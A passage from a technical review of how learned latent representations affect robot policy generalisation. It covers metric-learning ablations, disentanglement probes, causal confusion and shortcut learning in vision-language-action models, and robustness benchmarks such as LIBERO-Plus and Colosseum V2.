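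They ran these tests on six measurement-based tasks. The metric losses alone removed some noise, but a *self-prediction loss* generally gave a higher denoising factor. This loss trains the encoder so that the current latent and action predict the next latent. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction improved the denoising factor only a little, and adding a metric loss generally didn't improve it.

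The returns on the same six tasks suggest something similar. The table shows the average returns with and without *layer normalisation*, which rescales the numbers in each latent to a standard mean and spread. The second column lists what shapes the encoder besides the reinforcement learning objective.

| Method | Additional losses | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 435 | 546 |
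| DeepMDP | Rewards, next latents | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Metric, rewards, next latents | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Metric, rewards, next latents | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Metric | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Metric, rewards, next latents | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Metric, next latents | 776 | 772 |

SimSR already normalises its latents, so adding a normalisation layer hardly changes its result. With normalised latents, DeepMDP does slightly better than SimSR, even though it uses no metric. DBC differs from DeepMDP mainly in its metric loss, and its return is less than half of DeepMDP's. In another ablation, SimSR's performance depended heavily on self-prediction. Metric-learning methods therefore probably do well on these tasks mostly because they predict the next latent and normalise, not because they match distances.

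Luo and colleagues ran the isolated tests on only six tasks, all without images, so this conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to all 370 configurations. RAP, which uses a metric, was also the strongest method on most camera-based tasks. The results concern the approximate metrics that researchers can compute today. The original bisimulation metric ignores noise under any policy, but the on-policy version doesn't guarantee this, and the MICo distance between an observation and itself can be positive.

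### Which cheap checks predict generalisation?

Training a policy takes far more computing time than fitting a probe, so it would be useful to know which checks on an encoder predict how well policies trained on it will generalise. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a three-jointed robot finger that reaches for a cube in a bowl-shaped arena or pushes it to a goal.

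The study trained 240 encoders on simulated images with cubes in eight colours. Half were β-VAEs, which learn from single images, and half were Ada-GVAEs, which learn from pairs that share some factors. Each encoder compressed an image into ten numbers. The seven known factors that varied across the images were the robot's three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour.

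With the encoders frozen, the researchers trained 11,520 policies on cubes in four of the eight colours. They first trained 5,760, with 20 per encoder for reaching and ten for each of 96 encoders for pushing. They then trained another 5,760 with a penalty that encourages a policy to use few of its inputs. Each policy received the joint angles and velocities as well as the latent, so it needed the image mainly to locate the cube.

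The seven test environments were:

- the training environment;
- cubes in the four colours that the encoder knew but the policy didn't;
- cubes in colours that were new to both;
- a sphere instead of the cube, in each of these three sets of colours;
- the real robot, without any further training.

For reaching, some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with the reward on colours that were new only to the policy. But better disentangled encoders also tended to contain more accurate information about the factors. To separate the two effects, Träuble and colleagues predicted each reward from encoders with similar probe accuracy. The difference between the actual and predicted rewards no longer correlated with disentanglement. On colours that were also new to the encoder, they found no significant correlation even before this adjustment.

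An ordinary policy may have no reason to use separate coordinates, and the penalty on the policy's inputs was meant to give it one. The penalty improved generalisation, but generalisation still had no clear link to disentanglement. This is strong evidence against choosing encoders by MIG or DCI for this kind of task. It also undermines DARLA's rationale that giving colour its own coordinate should make a policy robust to new colours.

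Factor prediction worked much better, provided that the probes were tested under the same shift as the policy. A probe tested on familiar colours predicted the reward on colours that were new only to the policy, but not on colours that were also new to the encoder. Suppose two encoders both allow a probe to locate cubes of familiar colours to within 5 millimetres. On a new colour, the error may rise to 6 millimetres with one encoder and 60 with the other, and a test on familiar colours wouldn't show this difference.

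Träuble and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict each factor from images in some colours and measured its error on images in other colours, excluding the colour factor. This *generalisation score* correlated significantly with the reward under the same kind of shift, most strongly when the colours were new to the encoder. The correlation came mainly from the cube's position and rotation, which the policy had to infer from the image. The test needs only a modest set of labelled images and about a thousandth of the computation that learning to reach takes.

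The score is not always better than an ordinary probe. For policies with the input penalty, tested on colours from the encoder's training data, its correlation with reward disappeared after controlling for ordinary probe accuracy. The extra test is mainly worthwhile when the encoder itself will receive inputs unlike its training data.

The reaching policies worked surprisingly well on the sphere. In the training colours, every policy got within 5 centimetres of it on average, and almost 70% of the policies did so in colours that were new to both encoder and policy. But reaching requires only the object's position, so these results don't show that a grasping policy would work on a new shape.

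Träuble and colleagues tested 960 reaching policies on the real robot with a red cube. Many succeeded without any real-world training, and generalisation scores, especially those from real images, again predicted which encoders would do well. They then took 50 policies whose encoders scored high on real images and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% brought the finger within 5 centimetres of the cube. This last test had no comparison group of low-scoring encoders, so it doesn't show how much the selection helped, but the correlation across the larger set supports using these scores to choose encoders.

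### A protocol for the mug

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether an encoder and a grasping policy respond to a mug's handle and not to its colour. The gripper's finger is again 20 millimetres wide. The engineer renders 400 mugs in the same position and orientation, each with a random handle gap between 10 and 40 millimetres and one of 20 equally common colours. Five of these colours appeared in no training image. The thresholds below are examples, but the engineer should set them before seeing any results.

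1. Decode each mug's latent and measure the handle gap in the result. A typical error above 2 millimetres is a failure, because a difference that small can decide whether the finger fits. The decoder then can't reliably generate the mugs on which success depends, although the latent may still contain the width.

2. Train a probe to predict the gap from the latents of mugs in familiar colours, then test it on the five new ones. It fails if its typical error on the new colours exceeds 2 millimetres. If a probe trained on shuffled widths still does better than guessing the average, the test itself is faulty. A second probe that recovers colour doesn't count as a failure, because the policy may ignore colour.

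3. Find each mug's five nearest neighbours. About 5% would share its colour if the encoder ignored colour, and nearly all of them could if it sorted mugs by colour. A share above 20% is a failure, as are neighbours whose gaps differ by about 10 millimetres on average, which is no better than random pairs. An encoder that fails is unsuitable for a distance-based search for new mugs, though a policy may still work with it.

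4. Repaint each mug and measure how far its latent moves. Then restore the colour, change the gap by 10 millimetres and measure again. Put these distances into the denoising factor as Pos and Neg. If repainting moves the latent 1 unit and changing the handle moves it 4, the result is 0.6. A result of zero or less is a failure. Unlike random pairs, these pairs differ only in the handle, so an encoder can't score well by recording something else.

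5. If the latent has a separate part for colour, swap that part between two mugs and decode both. A change of more than 2 millimetres in either handle gap is a failure, since a search that varies only one part would also change the other.

6. Give the policy images of one mug in all 20 colours and compare the grasps it chooses. Then narrow the gap from 25 to 15 millimetres. The policy fails if repainting moves the grasp by more than 2 millimetres, or if it still tries to put the finger through the narrower gap. This is the most direct test of whether the policy uses a factor that a probe can recover.

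7. Run 100 grasps each with familiar colours, new colours and new handle shapes, and repeat them with a policy trained in the ordinary way. At a success rate of about 90%, two sets of 100 grasps can easily differ by 8 percentage points through chance alone. A larger drop on new colours is a failure. So is a policy that copes with every colour but does no better than the ordinary one on new handles, because its training has then made it robust only to paint.

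## When does an encoder keep the wrong factor or drop the right one?

An encoder that learns relevance from data can pick the wrong factor if relevant and irrelevant properties occur together. Suppose half the mugs in a training set are hard to grasp because of their handles and the other half are easy. In the data collected, 95% of the hard mugs happen to be red and 95% of the easy ones blue. A predictor that uses only colour classifies 95% of the training mugs correctly, but only 5% of the mugs in a kitchen where the pairing is reversed. Colour and difficulty have a *spurious correlation*, meaning that one predicts the other in the data without affecting it.

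An encoder can rely on colour even when training succeeds. Suppose colour gives the right answer for 95% of the training mugs, while the handle covers so few pixels that the encoder identifies it correctly for only 90%, with errors unrelated to colour. When the two clues disagree, colour is right about twice as often as shape, so the best possible predictor for this training set follows colour.

| What the predictor reads | Training mugs | Randomly recoloured mugs | Reversed pairing |
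|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Recolouring the training mugs at random makes colour useless, so the predictor can beat guessing only by using shape.

Data from one fixed distribution may not identify the relevant factor. If every hard mug were red and every easy one blue, "red mugs are hard" and "narrow handles are hard" would fit the data equally well, and more mugs from the same source wouldn't help. If the pairing held for only 95% of mugs, the exceptions would help, but a hidden property could still make colour look relevant. For example, if the red mugs also had a slippery glaze, colour would predict difficulty even among mugs of the same shape. Repainting a mug without changing its glaze would show whether colour itself affects difficulty. This is an *intervention*, which sets a property directly instead of just observing it.

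One can repaint a mug and measure again how difficult it is for the policy, or repaint it and reuse the old measurement. The second option takes less work but assumes that colour is irrelevant, which would be wrong if the task were to take the red mug. DRAGEN does something like measuring again. It simulates the mugs it generates, so it can correct a predictor that wrongly predicts that red mugs are difficult. This works less well if each step in the latent space changes colour and shape together.

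### Causal confusion

A policy that learns only from recorded demonstrations can come to rely on something that predicts the demonstrator's actions but doesn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) was apparently the first paper to address this problem directly. Its example is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a policy can learn to brake only when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the policy doesn't brake for a pedestrian. With the dashboard hidden, the same network would have to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian instead.

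Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the mistake, because they contain the same correlation. When de Haan and colleagues displayed the previous action as a number on the Pong screen, the imitating policy predicted held-out expert actions better but scored worse when it played. They also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, in which a policy given the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one without them, but drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, with wide variation).

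Their remedy is to find out which inputs the policy should use. They train one policy to work with any subset of its inputs by switching off a random subset during training and giving the policy a list of the remaining inputs. They then run the policy with different subsets and compare the returns. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, too many to test individually, so they fit a linear model that gives each input one weight based on how the return changes when that input is available. On two simple control tasks, this identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes. Asking an expert what to do in selected states also worked on those tasks, but not on the Atari games.

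For the games, a β-VAE first compressed the images. The method then switches whole latent coordinates on or off, so it cannot keep a cause and drop a nuisance when both share a coordinate. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the three numbers describing a simple car task, the return fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Disentanglement therefore helps a method that selects individual coordinates, even though it did not predict how well the robot-finger policies generalised.

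*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) avoids the need for expert queries or knowledge of the reward by intervening on an episode's starting state. On two simulated control tasks, its policy performed almost as well as one whose confusing inputs the researchers had removed by hand.

### What several training domains add

Varied training domains can replace some deliberate interventions. Suppose colour correctly predicts difficulty for 99% of the mugs from one shop and 93% of those from another, while the encoder's reading of shape is right for 90% in both. Colour is right for 96% of the pooled data, so ordinary training still selects it. But a red mug is hard with probability 0.99 in the first shop and 0.93 in the second, so no single estimate based on colour is best in both. Requiring the same predictor to be optimal in every shop therefore favours shape,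 even though shape is less accurate in training.

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, apply this requirement to reinforcement learning. Their method, IPO, looks for an encoder Φ and a policy π such that, for every training domain d,

π ∈ argmax over π′ of R_d(π′ ∘ Φ)

Here R_d is the average reward in domain d, and π′ ∘ Φ means that the policy acts on the encoder's output. To approximate a solution, IPO gives each domain its own policy and chooses actions using the average of these policies. It adjusts each policy in turn to increase the average policy's reward in that policy's domain. Under mild conditions, a point where no policy can be changed alone to increase this reward corresponds to an invariant policy.

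In one experiment, an agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained with red and green keys and was tested with grey ones. IPO earned an average reward of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained on both colours together. The spreads across ten training runs overlap (0.03 for IPO and 0.12 for PPO), so IPO's consistency may be a stronger result than its higher average.

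IPO's clearest gain came in a linear control problem with 1,000 distracting measurements that changed between domains. With five training domains, its cost in a new domain was 52.3, compared with 78.6 for ordinary gradient descent and 32.1 for a controller that knew the true state. IPO's cost fell from 78.8 with two training domains to 43.2 with ten, which suggests that the variety of domains matters about as much as the algorithm.

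These results are only indirect evidence about learned latents. In the key experiment, Sonar and colleagues fixed the encoder to pass on its input unchanged, so the policy had to ignore colour itself. In the linear problem, a learned encoder did about as well as a fixed one. The method also requires training domains that differ in ways that don't affect the best actions, so someone has to know which differences qualify. If colour were a correct guide for 95% of the mugs in both shops, the invariance requirement would not rule it out.

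### Shortcuts in generalist robot policies

Large datasets can have the same problem if each part comes from a different laboratory with its own camera, table and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. In a simulated scene, they instructed three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three picked up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in a different part of the collection. This kind of reliance on task-irrelevant features is called *shortcut learning*.

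Their analysis considers two sub-datasets that share no values of a relevant factor u, such as the object's position, or of an irrelevant factor v, such as the camera's viewpoint. Within each, u and v are independent. The normalised mutual information between them over the whole dataset is

4 / (D + 4)

where D is the sum of the four entropies of u and v within the two sub-datasets. With one position and one viewpoint in each, D is 0 and the result is 1, so viewpoint predicts position perfectly. With four equally common positions and four viewpoints in each, D is 8 bits and the result falls to 1/3.

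But the viewpoint still reveals which sub-dataset an image comes from, so the unnormalised information remains exactly 1 bit. Adding variety within each sub-dataset makes this bit a smaller share of what there is to learn, but removing it requires overlap between the sub-datasets.

An experiment on a real robot supports the case for overlap. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large pretrained network that maps images and an instruction to robot actions. In the training data, each of two objects appeared from only one of two camera viewpoints. When the researchers swapped the viewpoints, π0 succeeded in only 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75% and eliminated the observed shortcut, even though the original objects still never appeared in the swapped pairings during training. Generating synthetic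 images from the missing viewpoints raised success from 20% to 55%.

Adding variety to the training data can make a policy less robust if that variety is correlated with the task. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, a smaller VLA's success rate fell to zero on tasks shown from another task's viewpoint. Training data therefore needs to be diverse, and its irrelevant factors also need to vary independently of the relevant ones.

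Whether a model takes a shortcut depends on more than its training data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. SmolVLA showed no shortcut behaviour, although it is much smaller than π0. Replacing its pretrained vision-language model with the one used in π0 made it the most susceptible of the SmolVLA variants. The vision-language model with the best general benchmark scores also produced a policy with a high shortcut rate.

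They also measure the shortcut inside the network. For each training pairing of instruction and viewpoint, they average the final-layer features from which the model produces an action. They then cross the pairings and calculate

m = (distance to the instructed task's average − distance to the viewpoint's average) / distance between the two averages

If the crossed features lie 3 units from the instructed task's average and 1 from the viewpoint's, and the averages are 4 apart, m is 0.5. A positive value means the features reflect the viewpoint more than the instruction. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, m closely tracked the rate of shortcut behaviour (rank correlation 0.83). Because computing m also requires no robot trials, it is a useful check on a latent, though the experiment covers only two tasks.

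Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, *task scrubbing*, trains a classifier to predict the task from the visual features while training the visual part of the network to make that prediction harder. The features keep changing, so the instruction becomes the more reliable indicator of the task. They report that this improves success on crossed pairings and often eliminates the shortcut. They don't try to remove all task information from the images, which would be infeasible when the views differ strongly.

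Other recent methods try to separate the instruction's effect from that of the scene. *CofactVLA* (2026) compares the actions a model predicts with and without the instruction. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) train a policy to predict future latents that should not depend on the visual setting. They report 69.1% success on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of altered simulated scenes, 11.4 percentage points above the strongest baseline.

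### Reading relevance from an expert's actions

*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) tries to find the relevant features from demonstrations alone. It starts from the *Jacobian* of the expert's policy, a matrix of how much each part of the action changes with each feature of the scene. If the expert ignores the colour of the table, the column for that colour is all zeros. The robot can't compute this matrix because it has only the expert's recorded actions, so TransMASK learns a mask that should end up with a similar pattern.

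The mask M is a square matrix that turns the list of features s into a latent z = Ms. The weights in each row add up to 1, so giving more weight to one feature leaves less for the others. The mask is the same for every image and is trained with the ordinary imitation loss, the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's.

Parekh and colleagues explain the competition with two features. The expert uses s₁, while s₂ is a noisy copy, s₁ + ε. A row with weight w on s₁ produces

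z = w s₁ + (1 − w)(s₁ + ε) = s₁ + (1 − w)ε

The noise disappears when w is 1, so training should prefer the feature that the expert actually used.

The example depends on the irrelevant feature being noisier than the relevant one. Suppose the robot measures a handle gap with a typical error of 2 millimetres, while an irrelevant feature tracks the gap in the demonstrations with an independent error of 1 millimetre. The most accurate weighted average of the two gives the irrelevant feature 80% of the weight. For the same reason, TransMASK probably wouldn't solve the brake-light problem by itself, since the light predicts the expert's actions so well. Imitation gradients measure how useful a feature is for predicting the expert's actions in these demonstrations, not whether it caused them. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that accidental correlations in small datasets can make the mask keep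 irrelevant features.

TransMASK was tested in simulation on three tasks in which a robot had to move or rotate one object among several distractors. The features included a bounding box for each object, so each object had its own coordinates. During training, the mask kept most of its weight on the robot's state and the relevant boxes. TransMASK did better than all four baselines in the training scene. With a new table, new lighting and altered blocks, every method's performance fell by at least 45%. TransMASK still usually did best, although two baselines had trained on demonstrations from both scenes.

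The remaining drop probably comes partly from features of the whole image, which mix relevant and irrelevant information. The mask suppressed most of these features but left some with small weights, and those changed a lot in the new scene.

On a real robot arm, TransMASK learned each task from 20 to 25 demonstrations. When the researchers covered the table with a white sheet, it clearly beat ordinary imitation learning and a variational autoencoder, but only slightly beat CLASS, whose training data included both table surfaces. The abstract reports an improvement of at least 30% in changed scenes, while the introduction reports about 9% higher success than the next best baseline. These figures may use different measures, but the smaller one is safer to rely on. The results support feature selection when a scene is already divided into objects, but they don't show that the method can divide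 the scene itself.

### When the next task needs what the latent dropped

An encoder can also discard a factor that one task doesn't need but the next one does. If it drops colour, for example, the robot can't later learn to pick out the red mug. Training the policy for longer on the same latents doesn't help, because they don't contain colour.

Keeping an irrelevant factor, such as a mug's colour, is easier to correct than dropping a relevant one, because a policy can learn to ignore colour by training on mugs whose colour and difficulty vary independently. Keeping too much is therefore usually a problem of training data or efficiency, whereas later policies can't recover information from the latent space once the encoder has dropped it.

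This limit matters more as a robot takes on more tasks. Suppose a scene has 50 factors and each task depends on a random five of them. With one task, 90% of the factors are irrelevant. With ten tasks, about 35% are irrelevant to all of them, and with 20 tasks, only about 12% are. Real tasks have many factors in common, so the percentage would fall more slowly, but a latent for many tasks can safely discard much less than one built for a single task.

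Different parts of a learning algorithm may need different information for the same task. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* argues that estimating future reward accurately requires more information than choosing the best action. For example, a robot carrying a mug down a corridor may always need to move forward, while its expected reward depends on how far it still has to go. If both calculations share a latent, that latent has to encode landmarks that reveal the distance, and the policy can come to depend on them. Raileanu and Fergus use separate networks for the two calculations.

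### Narrow latents and general ones

A narrow latent makes most sense when the task is fixed, demonstrations are scarce and the surroundings will change. It prevents the policy from misusing cues that the latent leaves out, such as a brake light. It also saves capacity. Freed and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose world model has to reconstruct the leaves on nearby trees as faithfully as the traffic lights. Their method, VIBES, did much better than a reconstruction model when the background was moving.

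Wang (2025), in *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning*, gives a theoretical argument for compression. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the gap between a policy's average loss on its training data and on new data is at most about

√( (I(X; Z | Y) + I(φ; S)) / n )

I(X; Z | Y) is the information that the latent Z contains about the input X beyond what can be learned from the action Y. I(φ; S) is how much the encoder φ depends on the training set S, and n is the number of examples. If I(X; Z | Y) dominates, cutting it to a quarter reduces the bound as much as collecting four times as many examples.

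But the bound applies to new examples from the same distribution as the training data. A latent that holds only a mug's colour is highly compressed and would do well on more mugs with the same 95% pairing, so compression doesn't ensure that the latent keeps the right factor.

Compression can also remove relevant information. The *information bottleneck*, a standard way of compressing a latent, minimises λ I(s; z) − I(z; a), where a is the expert's action and λ sets the strength of the compression. Parekh and colleagues split the scene s into a relevant part μ and an irrelevant part η, which gives

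λ I(s; z) = λ I(η; z | μ) + λ I(μ; z)

The first term on the right penalises irrelevant information, as intended, but the second penalises relevant information too. The latent may keep distractors if λ is too small and lose relevant information if λ is too large. Wang likewise warns that compression often raises the training loss, which can cancel the benefit of a smaller gap.

A general latent makes most sense when nobody knows the robot's future tasks. It keeps colour, which the robot may later need to find a red mug, and a frozen pretrained encoder doesn't adapt to accidental features of a small set of demonstrations. Wang's bound favours such an encoder through the I(φ; S) term, provided the policy can still fit its training data, but Wang notes that in practice a frozen encoder often can't reach a very low training loss. Xing and colleagues' third-object experiment suggests another advantage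 of a general latent, because better data stopped the policy from using the viewpoint even though nothing was done explicitly to remove it from the latent.

The two approaches can be combined by keeping the encoder general and selecting features separately for each task. A mask like TransMASK's could select them from a frozen encoder. For 100 features the mask has only 10,000 weights, so learning a new one for each task would take little compute. Selecting shape for grasping would also leave colour available for the next task. The encoder's features would have to be separate enough for a mask to select them, and each task's demonstrations would still have to vary colour independently of shape.

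## Do large pretrained robot policies already ignore irrelevant variation?

Developers usually build a vision-language-action model (VLA) in three stages. They start with a model pretrained on images and text from the web, train it on recorded robot demonstrations so that it outputs actions, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of demonstrations for a particular robot and task. In the standard recipe, the robot stages only train the model to reproduce the demonstrator's actions, and no loss separates task-relevant factors from irrelevant ones.

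Broad data could still teach the model to ignore irrelevant factors. Web captions use the word "mug" for mugs of every colour, and demonstrations from many laboratories show similar grasps in front of different walls. If colour and background vary independently of the right action, relying on them does little to reduce the training loss. Fine-tuning can partly reverse this learning if every demonstration shows the same table under the same lamp. Large datasets also contain correlations, such as between viewpoint and task, that the model can learn as shortcuts.

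### Which changes cause failures?

Several VLAs succeed in over 95% of trials on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned it into 10,030 test tasks with seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in percent. The scores for the original OpenVLA and for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version with a different fine-tuning method, are the October 2025 results from *LIBERO-Plus*. The scores for π0.5, the successor to π0, come from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, June 2026), which takes them from another group's work.

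| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 95.2 |
| Light | 8.1 | 88.7 | 96.1 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 86.7 |
| Object layout | 28.5 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 | 86.5 |
| Camera position | 0.8 | 56.4 | 72.0 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 3.5 | 31.9 | 76.6 |
| All changed tasks | 15.6 | 69.6 | 84.6 |

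The two newer policies work well with new backgrounds and lighting, but OpenVLA doesn't, so pretraining on a large dataset is evidently not enough by itself.

The low scores for camera position and starting pose point to a different problem, because a policy has to adjust its actions to these changes, not ignore them. A new wall colour doesn't change the movement the arm should make, but an arm that starts further left has to move further right. Moving the camera changes which point on the table each pixel shows. Low scores here therefore don't mean that a policy has kept too much irrelevant information.

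The ranking also depends on how large Fei and colleagues made each change. For example, they moved the camera up to twice as far from the scene, or around it within cones of 15 to 75 degrees. Camera moves and new wall textures have no common scale, so the scores don't show which the policy is more sensitive to for changes of equal size.

Some of the robustness comes from a camera on the robot's wrist. OpenVLA-OFT uses this camera as well as an external one, and the tests moved only the external one. When the external camera moved, a version without the wrist camera succeeded in 10.4% of trials, and the version with it succeeded in 56.4%. With new backgrounds, the two versions did almost equally well (93.6% and 93.3%). When Fei and colleagues replaced the external view with a black image, three models still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of trials using the wrist camera.

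A policy can also look robust because it ignores something relevant. OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks hardly changed when the instruction was left blank. When researchers changed "alphabet soup" to "tomato sauce" in the instruction, and made similar substitutions in other tasks, success fell almost to zero and the robots tended to carry on with the original task. A high score on reworded instructions is therefore weak evidence that a policy follows them.

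Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene had little effect on several models, including π0, but moving the target object reduced success much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where the target would be. For a robot that must grasp a mug, this is a worse fault than sensitivity to colour, because grasping depends on the mug's position.

Changes can also be harder in combination than their separate effects suggest. Suppose a policy always succeeds in the original scene, but only 80% of the time with new lighting and 70% of the time with a moved camera. If the two effects were independent, it would succeed 56% of the time with both changes. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found lower success than independence would predict. Testing one factor at a time can therefore overestimate how well a policy will do in a new kitchen,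 where many things differ at once.

Varied training data helped considerably, even without any explicit separation of task-relevant from irrelevant variation. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations from varied scenes. Overall success rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With a new starting pose, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same automated process generated the training and test scenes, so these gains show that it helps to train on the kinds of change expected at test time, but not that the policy would cope with other kinds.

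### Object colour and object size

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark of 28 simulated tasks for robots with one or two arms. It tests changes to an object's colour and texture separately from changes to its size and starting position, which is close to the distinction between a mug's paint and its shape, but it doesn't vary friction or mass. The researchers compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy without pretraining. They trained both on 100 unaltered demonstrations per task and ran 200 attempts at each task under each change.

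Visual changes reduced ACT's success rate by about 29 percentage points on both the one-armed and two-armed tasks. They reduced π0.5's by 7.7 points on the one-armed tasks and 9.9 points on the two-armed tasks. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5's training on web data and larger image encoder explain the difference. But the averages combine four changes to object colour or texture with seven others, including lighting, camera position and extra objects, so they don't isolate the effect of an object's colour.

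The comparison also favors π0.5 because it started from a lower success rate and so had fewer successes to lose. Without any changes, it succeeded on 21.2% of one-armed and 12.6% of two-armed attempts, compared with 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT. The averages for each change leave out tasks with an initial success rate below 10%, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Another of the paper's results allows a rough estimate of the relative loss. Rewording the instructions for two-armed tasks reduced π0.5's success by 24.0 points, or 63.6% in relative terms, which implies a starting rate of about 38% on the tasks included. From that starting rate, a visual drop of 9.9 points would eliminate about a quarter of π0.5's successes, which is much less reassuring than the absolute figure suggests.

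The two models also received different amounts of training. On the two-armed tasks, π0.5 trained for 250,000 steps on batches of four examples, or a million examples in total, while ACT trained for 230,000 steps on batches of 256, or about 59 million. Morgan and colleagues say these settings are standard for each type of model, but too little fine-tuning may explain some of π0.5's low initial success.

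Changing a relevant physical factor doesn't always reduce success. Making the manipulated object larger had no effect on success or improved it, since a large banana is easier to scoop up than a small one. Size is relevant by the cost test, but only changes in one direction make the task harder, and random resizing may not include them. Random starting positions were much more harmful, reducing π0.5's success by 12.9% on one-armed tasks and 51.4% on two-armed ones.

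The clearest failure to ignore an irrelevant change involved language. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning reduced π0.5's success on two-armed tasks by 63.6%, almost as much as removing the instruction (72.2%). Either change barely affected ACT's success, probably because ACT ignored the instruction and identified the task from the scene.

Morgan and colleagues repeated five tasks on a real robot, but only with ACT. The relative effects of the changes differed from those in simulation by 12.3 percentage points on average. This supports using the simulator to find weaknesses, but the comparison between ACT and π0.5 comes entirely from simulation.

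### Random changes and worst cases

A policy that copes with random backgrounds may still fail with one particular background. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, a framework first published in September 2025, search for such cases by adjusting three kinds of simulator settings:

- the rotation of an important object about all three axes;
- the position, spread and brightness of a light;
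- the position of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, on the table.

In each of 50 rounds, the search draws ten candidate settings from a normal distribution, runs the policy in each, and shifts the distribution towards the most damaging ones. A setting scores higher if it changes the policy's actions, with a large bonus if the robot fails the task. The bonus matters because a robot can move differently and still succeed. Like the search in geometric red-teaming, this search uses simulated outcomes directly and needs no learned latent.

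The table gives average failure rates in percent over the four groups of LIBERO tasks. Without any changes, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 4.7% of trials and π0.5 in 4.0%.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT, random | OpenVLA-OFT, worst found | π0.5, random | π0.5, worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated object | 42 | 68 | 35 | 86 |
| Light | 26 | 48 | 5 | 12 |
| Picture on the table | 21 | 56 | 12 | 46 |

The picture is the clearest test of whether π0.5 ignores irrelevant variation, because it lies on the table without covering the target object. Placing it at random raises the failure rate by only 8 percentage points, but the worst position found raises it by 42. Testing only random positions would therefore overstate how well π0.5 ignores distractors. The evidence that it ignores lighting changes is stronger, because even the worst lighting found by a directed search raised the failure rate only to 12%.

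The 86% failure rate under rotation is harder to interpret. Rotation is relevant to the task because a cup lying on its side requires a different grasp. Liu and colleagues allowed every orientation, and some may leave no workable grasp. The failure rate therefore probably reflects both weaknesses of the policy and tasks that are hard for any policy.

The damaging settings were quite specific. On one group of tasks, widening the search's final distribution of rotations tenfold reduced π0.5's failure rate from 98% to 18%. Such settings may be rare in practice, but a robot that works in one kitchen for months could encounter the same bad arrangement every day.

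Training on the damaging cases can still make a large pretrained policy more robust, at least to the kinds of change included in the search. In a separate comparison, this training cut π0.5's worst-case failure rate from 45.5% to 24.3% for pictures, from 12.3% to 6.3% for light and from 85.8% to 56.8% for rotations. The failure rate in unaltered scenes rose only from 4.0% to 5.0%.

The newest model tested in these results is π0.5, from 2025. Its developer, Physical Intelligence, has since described a successor, so current robot models may score higher.

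### Does explicit separation still help?

Tsagkas and colleagues separate *where* the robot should act from *what* it should do there. Their model, w²VLA, receives an instruction in two parts, an object and a skill, such as "banana" and "rotate 90°". A frozen vision-language model compares the object's name with each patch of the image and produces a heatmap of its likely location. The action network starts from a history of the robot's joint states, adjusts it first with visual features, then with the heatmap and finally with the skill. Each of the last two adjustments has the form

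h′ = γ(σ) ⊙ h + β(σ)

Here h is the network's current description of the robot's state, σ is the heatmap or skill signal, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Small networks learn the scaling γ and the shift β. During training, w²VLA also hides all the ordinary visual features half the time, so that the policy can't rely entirely on an object's appearance.

The main experiment paired each skill with one object. In one of four scenes, the robot saw 16 demonstrations of rotating a carrot and 16 of moving a banana backwards. The researchers then asked it to rotate the banana. Each attempt could earn three points, one each for choosing the right object, performing the right skill and completing the task. The table shows the percentage of points earned on a real robot. OTTER is another VLA with a frozen vision-language model.

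| Policy | Familiar pairs | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OTTER | 93.8 | 30.6 |
| π0.5 | 95.8 | 38.2 |
| w²VLA | 95.1 | 91.7 |

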